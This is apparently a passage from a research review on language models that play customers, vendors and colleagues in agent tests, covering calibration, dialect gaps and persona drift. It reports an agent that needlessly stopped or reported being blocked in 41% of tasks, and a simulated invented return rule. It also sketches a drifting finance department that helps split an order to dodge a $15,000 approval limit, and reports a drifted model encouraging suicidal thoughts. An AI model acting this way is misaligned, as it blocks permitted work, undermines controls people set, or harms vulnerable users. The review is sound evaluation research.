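*Lost in Simulation* tested a more varied set of people on fewer tasks. The participants were speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), split into three age groups for each dialect, and adults aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, which had 22. Every participant worked on four retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

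The tasks came from a pool of 18. To build the pool, the team ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by success rate, and took three from each of the six possible rates, from 0% to 100%.

Before bringing in people, the team compared four simulators on all 115 retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that tested two agents, each with a different simulator, could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

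With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
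|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The differences between countries could be chance, but the gap between the two groups of Americans is too large for that, and it remained when the team allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among those aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the AAVE group there was small. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. One visible cause is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong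 item or address, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see the gap between the groups.

Changing the persona improved results for some groups and worsened them for others. Telling the simulator to use polite words sparingly improved calibration for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but worsened it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenya by 8.6.

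### Why one study finds inflation and the other underestimation

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that simulated customers inflate an agent's success, while *Lost in Simulation* reports that they understate it on the hardest tasks. Part of the disagreement arises because the second study defined the hardest tasks as those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, so its success with people could only be the same or higher. Some tasks also met that definition by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and even a perfect simulator would then seem to understate the agent's success.

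Chance alone probably doesn't explain a rise to 30.8%. Simulated customers may also contribute, because they sometimes ruin a task themselves, as in 12% of the retail conversations that Barres and colleagues checked. Real people can also improvise when instructions are awkward. But with three tasks at each level, one odd task could produce much of the effect.

The fall from 60% to 39.0% is better evidence of inflation. The agent's success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68% with GPT-4o as the customer, so if anything, chance in the selection should have raised the 60% group's success rate on a second try.

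The studies' overall averages disagree less than their headline results suggest. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. Speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6%, so the inflation in the American average comes entirely from AAVE speakers. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4o to be among the better-calibrated simulators. Its calibration error was 9.6 points, and the average success rates can't differ by more than that. The 77.8% came from a different simulator. Together, the studies suggest that inflation is common but depends on which model plays the customer and which people it stands for, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct a benchmark score.

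### Why a more capable model need not be a better simulator

Zhou and colleagues compared the index with scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stronger models reliably made better simulated customers only among OpenAI's models, where index scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's old and small Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its far stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

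A likely reason is that developers train models to be clear, patient and helpful assistants, and customers often are none of these. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on records of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. For each response, they measured the probability a model gave to what the person actually did. Models trained only to predict text did better than versions of the same models trained further as assistants. The effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling the model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts hardly improved its predictions, which suggests that personas consisting mostly of such facts may not make simulated customers much more realistic.

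By contrast, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were better at predicting how groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions. It tested 45 models, and their scores also correlated strongly with scores on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, though it ranks 28th of 31 on the User-Sim Index.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues asked assistant models what percentage of a group would choose each answer, whereas a simulated customer has to behave like one member of the group for a dozen messages. A strong model may correctly predict that many customers are curt and still write courteous paragraphs when it plays one. Even in *SimBench*, training models as assistants improved their predictions where most people agreed but worsened them where opinion was divided.

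If training causes the problem, different training might fix it. Phan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter simulator scored above leading commercial models on RealUserSim, a test of how closely simulated users behave like real ones. However, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that most fine-tuned simulators sound more natural than prompted ones but leave out more of what they were supposed to ask for. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), showing models real users' messages made 11 of 12 sound more like those users, but most of the models' signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction became no more accurate.

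Newer models may even have reversed one of the faults, pushing back more often than people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's next message in 1,777 real chats where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna did so after 27.1% of each. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges, more than twice as often as people.

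Real and simulated users also objected for different reasons. GPT-6 Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user. In one chat, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while the simulated one refuted it. Language models did all the labelling in this study, and the chats had no task to complete. Still, Zhou and colleagues' finding of too little pushback may not hold for models newer than those they tested, so a developer using one should measure it again.

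### Are paid participants a fair standard?

The people in both τ-bench studies were paid to play customers from a script and had no money of their own at stake, which could bias the comparison. Participants in a hurry may type less than real customers, which would exaggerate the simulators' wordiness. They are probably also less angry than a real customer who got the wrong refund, which would hide part of the gap between simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each conversation and dropped those in which the participant played the role badly, so the most erratic people are missing.

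Acting from a script can also lower the agent's success rate. In one script, the customer wants a keyboard with clicky switches, but only if it is also full-size and backlit. A participant who overlooks the condition will approve the wrong exchange, which τ-bench counts as a failure. Real customers may be vague or change their minds, but they have no script to misread. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, against 40.0% with simulated customers. If many of the failures blamed on people came from misreading the script, simulated customers inflate success by less than the raw figures suggest.

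Studies of people pursuing their own aims avoid this problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with the users in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 with a minimal persona and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 with a detailed one. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave much more praise. The same faults therefore appear when the people in the comparison aren't acting. However, these people were chatbot users, not customers, and the study didn't measure whether an agent succeeded more often with simulated users.

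Role-play is least informative about decisions, because the script sets them in advance. For example, a participant told to return an item can't decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a spouse for their child. Payment records showed that 793 customers bought. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message from the conversation so far. Another language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

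When given a plain persona, Claude played reluctant customers as too receptive. Among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price. The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. An agent that practised with the simulated customers would learn to pitch more.

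Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error nearly disappeared, but the simulator was still too keen for people who never bought (by 0.10 of a stage) and was now too reluctant for those who did (by 0.19). These errors almost cancel across the whole group because 28% of the customers bought. Even a perfect simulator would show errors in both directions if it saw only the conversation, because customers know things about their own intentions that the conversation doesn't reveal. It would look too keen beside people who later refused and too reluctant beside people who later paid. Chen's conclusion that prompting can't fix the problem therefore goes too far. The study also can't measure how often customers stop replying, since each comparison starts from a message that a real customer sent.

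### Simulated negotiators

Comparisons with human negotiators are fewer and smaller. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic comparison of people and language models in adversarial dialogue over many turns.

The comparison closest to a vendor's situation is a house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The seller would accept as little as $225,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the typical price was $225,000, so the buyer got the whole gain. Sellers played by these models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

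The models also responded poorly to bargaining power. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides and full details of the house, the typical price was $235,000 whether the prompt put the seller or the buyer in a strong position. These were small models from 2024 and 2025. Because each bargained with a copy of itself, the prices don't show whether a soft seller or a stubborn buyer was responsible.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) hints at the same softness. It describes model-played buyers that answered an offer with an even lower price and still got a deal. The researchers thought a human seller would probably have stalled, but they didn't test this with people. Similar results also don't prove similar behaviour. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people did,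 but through a different process.

Simulations with several parties can err in the opposite direction, reaching too few agreements. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had language models play a regulator and the interest groups it consults, with 15 turns to agree on a rule before the regulator decided alone. They failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Turning on the models' reasoning mode led to more concessions and more varied moves, but never to an agreement. When each party instead kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement, and in some set-ups all of them did. Andric had no matching human group, but about a third of real negotiations of this type reach full consensus, so neither extreme looks realistic.

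### Which errors would matter for a vendor or a finance department

None of these studies compares a simulated sales representative or finance officer with a real one, so we have to judge how relevant they are to the chair purchase. A simulated vendor's most damaging fault is probably volunteering information. If the wholesaler reveals that it would accept as little as $90, the agent gets no practice at finding that out. The next most damaging is probably receptiveness to pressure, because it changes which tactics work. A rule-governed vendor largely avoids both faults, as long as the language model that writes its messages doesn't know its lowest price.

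A simulator that objects only to false statements would also be a bigger problem as a vendor than as an approver. If the agent truthfully says that a competitor charges $95, a real sales representative has good reason to resist, but the simulator would give way. The same behavior would do less harm in a simulated finance officer, whose job is closer to checking facts. The greater danger with a simulated finance department is that it may be too helpful. It might approve the order without the second quote, or explain exactly which document is missing when a real department would send only a link to the policy or not reply for a week. Code can enforce the rule about the quote, but the developer would still have to make the department slow and unhelpful on purpose.

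Politeness should matter little unless the agent learns to treat it as a sign that a vendor will give way. Many suppliers write in a second language or in a variety of English that simulators rarely produce. The AAVE result suggests that an agent trained only on fluent, standard prose may misread their quantities or delivery terms.

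## Measurements of persona drift over long interactions

Most studies that compare simulated counterparties with people average behaviour over a whole conversation, which hides any persona drift. To detect drift, researchers have to measure behaviour several times in each conversation.

### Asking the same questions again

One method is to question the model about its persona before the conversation starts and repeat the questions as it goes on. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a system for generating conversations between two language models, uses three questions: what values guide the character's decisions, how the character copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates the character at this stage of life. Before each turn, a separate call gives the model its persona, the conversation so far and the three questions. The answers are never added to the conversation, so the measurement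 doesn't affect it.

A program then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares it with the embedding of the first answer:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(first answer, answer at turn t)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means the answer hasn't changed in meaning. The largest possible drift is 2. If the chair vendor first says it protects its margin and hates wasting time, and 20 messages later says it wants a solution that works for everyone, the drift rises.

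The score measures distance from the model's own first answers, so a vendor that starts and stays unrealistic shows no drift. A model can also describe its persona correctly after it has stopped acting on it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in character even as they acted less in character in free conversation.

For a buying agent, the worst omission is that none of the three questions is about a decision. Even a question about the vendor's lowest price might not help, because "I can't go below $90" and "I can't go below $80" have nearly the same embeddings, even though the difference on 200 chairs is $2,000.

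Tone is also a poor guide to decisions. In one negotiation that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4, as the seller, cut its price from 55 to 29.72 over seven rounds, while its messages stayed equally cooperative. Sellers are supposed to concede, so a falling price isn't drift in itself. To recognise drift in prices, a developer needs to know how people space their concessions. In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, people held firm for long stretches and conceded in sharp bursts, whereas GPT-4.1-mini hardly held firm at all as a buyer.

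A more direct test would give the counterparty the same decision at several points in the interaction. A developer could copy a negotiation after 2, 10 and 20 messages, add the same $98 offer to each copy, and sample many replies. If the vendor accepts 20% of the time after 2 messages and 60% after 20, and the messages in between were only about delivery and colours, the vendor has drifted. The same test would work for an order that lacks its second quote.

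### From eight rounds to a hundred

In the best-known early measurement, from 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to a copy of itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. They suspected that the model's attention to its instructions fades. A language model weighs all the text in its prompt when it chooses each word, and the weights add up to 1. If every word had equal weight, a 300-word persona would get 75% of the total after 100 words of conversation and 3% after 10,000. Real models don't weigh words equally, but the persona still shares the total with more text as the conversation grows.

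In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models answer 36 personal questions about subjects such as friendship, regret and death. They ran 20 conversations with each of nine models and tracked changes with psychological questionnaires. Larger models drifted more, and size affected drift more than which company had made the model.

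This comparison doesn't show that small models make steadier vendors, because the models had no persona and it measured changes in their default manner. The small models also often talked about being an AI, and a model that never takes on a human character has less to drift from. When Choi and colleagues gave personas to the two models that had drifted most, they found that a persona may not keep a model consistent.

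In both studies each model was talking to a copy of itself, so the drift could come from the length of the conversation or from the partner's influence. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) removed the partner's influence by sending every model messages from the same fixed lists. Seven models each played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations used interview questions about the character, and others used ordinary requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

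The models kept to their personas less as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was larger when the messages were requests. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave with no persona. Even the longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of the model's context window, so the model could still read all of it. A language model did most of the scoring, but it agreed reasonably well with a human rater on a sample of 250 items.

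The result is discouraging for simulated vendors because purchasing consists largely of requests. An agent asks for a quote, a delivery date and a discount, and each message prompts the model to be helpful. One of the tests also measured a decision, whether to answer harmful questions. Models with a persona were at first more willing to answer them than models without one, but the difference shrank as the conversation went on. A persona's effect on approvals might fade in the same way.

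A model's drift also depends on its partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages ended up in a different region of the embedding space from other models' messages, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed little while its partners moved strongly towards it, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. Two buying agents built on different models could therefore face noticeably different vendors by the twentieth message, even if the vendor's persona and underlying model are the same. However, Ko and Geiping measured style and argument, so their results don't show that a price would move.

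### Customers who start to sell

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a purchase, pairing a customer agent with a seller agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or negotiate a supply contract. Each agent had private goals and tools, and each conversation ended with a deal or after 12 turns per agent. The researchers examined more than 2,500 conversations for echoing, in which one agent drops its role and adopts its partner's. For example, a customer agent might start recommending a room package as though it worked for the hotel.

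Depending on the customer's model, echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, and it began at turn 7.6 on average. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations, while GPT-5's rate stayed between 2% and 10%. Letting models reason before they replied lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%. The usual measure of success did not reveal the echoing, because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal.

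Customers echoed much more often than sellers, perhaps because models learn mostly to speak for the business side. Supply negotiations also had the lowest rates for most models. Both findings suggest that a simulated vendor is less prone to echoing than a simulated customer, but the study included 22 customer set-ups and only three sellers. The exact rates are also uncertain because GPT-4o was used to detect echoing. It agreed with human annotators 91% of the time in this study, but in Luo and Laban's experiments another model flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of one set of conversations where people found none.

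A simulated vendor can stay in its role but become less firm as a negotiation goes on. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) tests a freight broker's pricing formula on simulated trucking companies. In the coded version, a "hardliner" barely moves from its opening price and walks away if the broker hasn't covered 60% of the price range by round 8. When language models played the trucking companies, the broker reached agreement more often. This is consistent with model-played hardliners continuing to negotiate when they should walk away, but the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether they became less firm over time or were less firm from the first round.

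There is also evidence that a stubborn persona can hold, though much less well against a buyer trained for the task. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), buyers faced a seller with an unyielding persona. GPT-5.4 reached a deal only 6.64% of the time, and two large open models did about as badly. A trained 30-billion-parameter buyer reached a deal 40.04% of the time. Some of the trained buyer's deals may reflect good bargaining, and others may reflect phrases that happen to make a language model follow its instructions less closely, but the deal rate can't distinguish between them.

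### The Assistant Axis

In several of these results, the persona gives way to the model's default character, the helpful assistant. Luo and Laban suggest that models "snap back" to it because they are rarely trained to play the user. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to locate that default inside a model.

The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, for each role and for its default persona. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average across all the roles. Projecting the activations for a new message onto this direction gives a single number, which is high when the model is behaving like its default persona.

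Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their default assistant persona during coding and other well-defined tasks, but drifted from it in response to emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. To prevent such drift, the researchers used activation capping, which pulls the activations that track this persona back whenever they leave their normal range. This reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

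A simulated hard bargainer fails in the opposite way, by returning to the assistant persona. Measured on the axis, this failure looks like an improvement, and capping would make it happen sooner. A developer could instead treat a rising number as a warning, but this requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't offer for most commercial models. The subject matter also makes this failure more likely, since a well-defined task such as ordering office chairs keeps a model near its default.

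The axis is even less useful for measuring drift in a simulated finance department. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are among the roles closest to the assistant end, so a simulated finance officer starts near the point it would drift toward. Its position on the axis might hardly change while it goes from strict to obliging.

Suppose the agent asks for approval of 200 chairs at $98 each, a total of $19,600, without a second quote. The simulated department correctly refuses. The agent replies that the vendor's price expires on Friday. A department that stays in character repeats the requirement, but one that is slipping back into the assistant persona treats the deadline as a user's problem and tries to help. It explains what kind of quote would do, then offers to draft a justification, then accepts a screenshot of a competitor's website. Finally, it points out that two orders of 100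 chairs, at $9,800 per order, would both be under the $15,000 limit.

Every message in that exchange could sound like a finance officer, and the department might still answer that it enforces the purchasing policy if asked about its values in a probe. Some real officers would also help with the first two steps, but the last one defeats the purpose of the rule, and an agent that trains with this department may learn to split its orders. A later section discusses a real example of this danger, the lenient manager agent in Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run shop.

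### Drift between test conditions

A simulated counterparty can also differ between two tests that start from the same persona. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A persona is always an incomplete description, so the model infers the missing details from the rest of its prompt, including what the agent says. In their example, a 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from differences between the two versions of the man.

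For a developer comparing two buying agents, the average discount with agent a is

Σ (share of vendor type x, given agent a) × (discount that type x gives agent a)

In a fair experiment, both agents face the same shares of tough and easy vendors. Suppose tough vendors give 4% off, easy ones give 12%, and both agents bargain equally well. If a formal agent leads the model to play a tough vendor 75% of the time, the average discount is 6%. If a chatty agent leads it to play a tough vendor 25% of the time, the average is 10%. The chatty agent appears to be 4 percentage points better, but only because it faced easy vendors more often. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

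To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about things that the experiment can't have changed, such as race or citizenship. They compute the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions. In one experiment, the simulated person read one of two slanted statements about immigration before answering a survey. In others, an assistant recommended a book or film in a positive or negative way. They tested most of the six models with 100 personas and ran 30 trials of each persona.

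The answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. Some of the survey difference may be genuine, because the check covered opinions on matters such as terrorism as well as fixed traits such as race, and a slanted statement can change a real person's opinions. Two of the weaker models showed very little of the effect in the film experiment, which suggests that the effect partly results from a model's ability to infer who would be having such a conversation. It may therefore be larger in better models.

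The remedy is to fill in more of the persona, so that the model has less to infer. After a first round of simulations, Lin and colleagues asked each simulated person for further details, picked one answer at random from the two conditions combined, and wrote it into the persona in both conditions. Adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased the differences. Adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the experiment usually reduced them, although this had little effect on one model in the conversations about books and films. The experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours in total, partly because each new batch of details required rerunning the simulations.

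Details of a vendor's stock and costs should therefore help more than the representative's age or home state. As a check, the developer could ask the vendor after each negotiation how many people it employs. If the answer depends on which agent the vendor has just talked to, the comparison between the agents isn't fair.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* is the most careful comparison of remedies within a conversation. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's latest behaviour, not the student's self-description, on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from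 27.5 to 7.6, so newer models still drift a great deal.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole persona every eight messages | Drift 35% slower | The persona's length in extra text, three times |
| A two-sentence reminder every eight messages | Drift 22% slower | Almost nothing |
| An instruction about the particular behaviour that has slipped | Drift 87% slower | Four models to rate behaviour and one to write instructions |
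| Stating one's role in every reply | Echoing down to about 9% | A fixed reply format |
| Relabelling the history for each speaker | Echoing down from 9–82% to none | A small change to the program |
| Training for consistency | Inconsistency down by more than 55% | Further training and access to the model |

The first three figures describe how fast the score fell after the eighth message, when the remedies began. Even with the targeted instructions, the average score dropped from 26.6 to 18.9. That result may also overstate how well the instructions worked, because the corrections were based on the same questionnaire that measured their success. For a simulated vendor, an equivalent instruction would be "you have offered two concessions in a row without getting anything in return". Giving such instructions requires a way to rate bargaining behaviour during the negotiation.

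Waiting for signs of drift before repeating the persona or the reminder didn't help. Overall scores were no higher than on a fixed schedule, and the monitoring triggered more interventions, typically four or five instead of three. Each reminder was in the prompt for only one reply, and its effect soon wore off. On the fixed schedule, scores hardly changed over a four-message stretch with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over one without. Reminding a vendor more often is easy, but it may have a drawback that this study didn't measure. When Shekkizhar and colleagues refreshed the agents' roles during a conversation, the exchange became disordered.

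Relabelling addresses a fault in how many simulations store the conversation. Chat models expect a transcript that marks one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. If both agents read the same transcript, the labels are wrong for at least one of them, and that agent may continue in its partner's role. Luo and Laban keep a neutral record outside the conversation and convert it for each agent, so that its own messages are marked as its own. Human annotators found no echoing after this change, but drift in the probe answers fell by only 0.006 to 0.042 on the scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling is worth using in any simulated negotiation, though mostly to prevent role reversal.

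*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports the figure for training from Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning with persona-consistency scores as the reward. This training has the same weakness as the probes, because the reward doesn't depend on realism.

The surest way to stop decisions from drifting is to use a rule-governed counterparty, which leaves only the wording to the language model.

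## Where the personas' facts come from and how they are kept current

Even a rule-governed counterparty can go out of date, because a simulation depends on facts about the organisation, people's habits in dealing with AI agents, and the language model that plays the part, all of which change at different speeds.

Facts such as prices, staff and approval rules are the easiest to correct. If the wholesaler's minimum price rises to $100, a developer can edit one line of code, as long as someone passes on the news. People's habits change without any announcement, so a developer needs recent conversations to notice the change. A sales representative who hears from a buying agent once a month may answer it as if it were a person. After a year of daily messages from agents, the representative may paste in standard replies, or use wording that has made other agents pay more.

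Replacing the language model changes every persona at once, even if the real organisation has not changed. Developers often have to replace it because AI companies withdraw old versions of their models. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter by having different language models simulate software that professionals use, such as a hospital's room records or a shop's returns system. Eight agents completed 67.9% of tasks on average when Gemini 3 Flash ran the simulation, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. The researchers had used Gemini to check that the tasks were solvable, which gave that model an advantage, but GPT-5.2 also broke its instructions. For example, it left the only suitable database specialist out of a staff list, so the agent passed an urgent ticket to a manager.

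In another task, GPT-5.2 refused to accept a return because the 30-day window had passed. Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule, but the order was from November 2023 and the simulation ran in 2026, so a human clerk might well have refused too. The old date caused no problems until the simulation used a model that checked dates. These simulations produced database entries rather than messages from people, but a simulated finance department that invented a rule or forgot an approver would cause the same kind of failure.

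### Simulated workplaces

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software start-up in which an agent attempts 175 office tasks and can message colleagues played by a language model. Each colleague has a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects. In one task, the agent has to find the finance director, David Wong, and ask him to settle some ambiguous questions. The company's files contain data from real software projects and material written by researchers with experience in similar jobs. Because the profiles don't describe any particular firm, they can't become outdated as profiles of real employees could, but nobody can check them against real employees either.

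Simulated colleagues sometimes say things their profiles don't call for. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a conversation in which the simulated chief technology officer unexpectedly asked how long some code repositories would be offline. It calls this highly realistic because people often ask for clarification before approving something. A buying agent would benefit from practising with such an approver. But the question came from the language model, not the profile, so a different model might have approved without asking.

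By default, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays every colleague and grades the work that code can't check. Xu et al. built the company from software that anyone can run so that scores would remain comparable over time. But the simulated colleagues depend on Anthropic continuing to offer the model, which it has since retired.

Later projects reuse both the company and the method. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adds cloud-computing tasks and more than 18,000 software tools to the same start-up. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) keeps its simulated colleagues' personas and task details in a few text files, which it copies into a package containing the whole environment. To update a colleague, a developer would edit the files and build a new package. This makes versions easy to track, but nothing in the package shows whether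 the files are still accurate.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, handles change better by generating a company in which every job, project and event has a date, and access rights follow from each employee's job history. The program can therefore reconstruct what was true on any day in the simulated six months. It also works out correct answers from the rules that apply. In one example, three training runs of a machine-learning model finish, and the laboratory allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. Run B has the best score but used more data, so the correct decision is to promote Run A.

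A developer could use dated rules like these to test the chair-buying agent on the day before a policy change and the day after. Chen and colleagues' facts are consistent, but they don't describe a real company. A language model expands a short description of a business, and other programs generate the rest. The simulated coworkers send only messages that the program prepares in advance, so the agent can't get help by asking them a question. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks waiting for it, more than any other model, but came seventh of 17 overall because it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted. Other models completed some of the same tasks without asking, so many of these questions were unnecessary, but the benchmark can't show whether a reply would have helped.

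In *MiniCorp* (October 2026), Zeng, Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play the staff of an online shop, who message one another and propose decisions each week. A chief executive, also played by a model, approves or rejects the proposals, and code works out how customers and competitors respond. The facts about the market come from 316 search phrases in Amazon's autocomplete, rules for consumer choice adapted from the business game *Capitalism II*, and published figures on matters such as supplier delays and defect rates. Where studies give a range, the program picks a value at the start of the run and keeps it throughout.

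The chief executive comes closest to a simulated finance department in these workplaces. It rejected 29% of proposals about stock and logistics and 25% of those about advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those about quality problems. Zeng and colleagues note that its instructions didn't tell it to examine spending more closely. But they had no rejection rates from a real company, so 29% could be far too strict or far too lenient.

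Zeng and colleagues compared the simulated market with published research. A 20% discount for four weeks raised sales by 71%, and sales were still 31% higher in the four weeks after the price went back up. After a two-week stock shortage, 59% of the total loss in sales occurred once the goods were available again. Lasting effects like these fit studies of real shops. The direction of the effects is weak evidence that the market is realistic, because the designers had already made recent sales improve a product's search ranking. Their size and duration are better evidence, since Zeng and colleagues didn't tune the simulator to match them. All four tests examined the market, so they can't show whether the simulated staff behave like real staff.

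Business benchmarks tie their suppliers more directly to real prices. Vending-Bench looks up real suppliers during the test, and E-Commerce Bench uses data from a real sales platform, as the next section describes.

### Behaviour taken from records

None of these workplaces bases its personas' writing style on messages from the people they represent. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbot users. It uses 13,998 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, all in English and with at least three substantive exchanges. GPT-4o turned each person's messages into a profile of up to 15 instructions, with examples in the person's own words, for a total of 7,275 profiles. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people".

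To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 of the real conversations with and without them. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each simulated conversation matched the real one on five characteristics. Without a profile, only 6% to 8% matched on the four that describe manner, such as vocabulary, patience and pace, because the simulated users wrote polished, formal prose. With a profile, 26% to 39% matched. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. The researchers removed any example that came from the conversation under test, so the simulator couldn't copy it. But GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both speakers and judged the results, so it may have accepted its own imitation of a person's style as a match more often than a human judge would.

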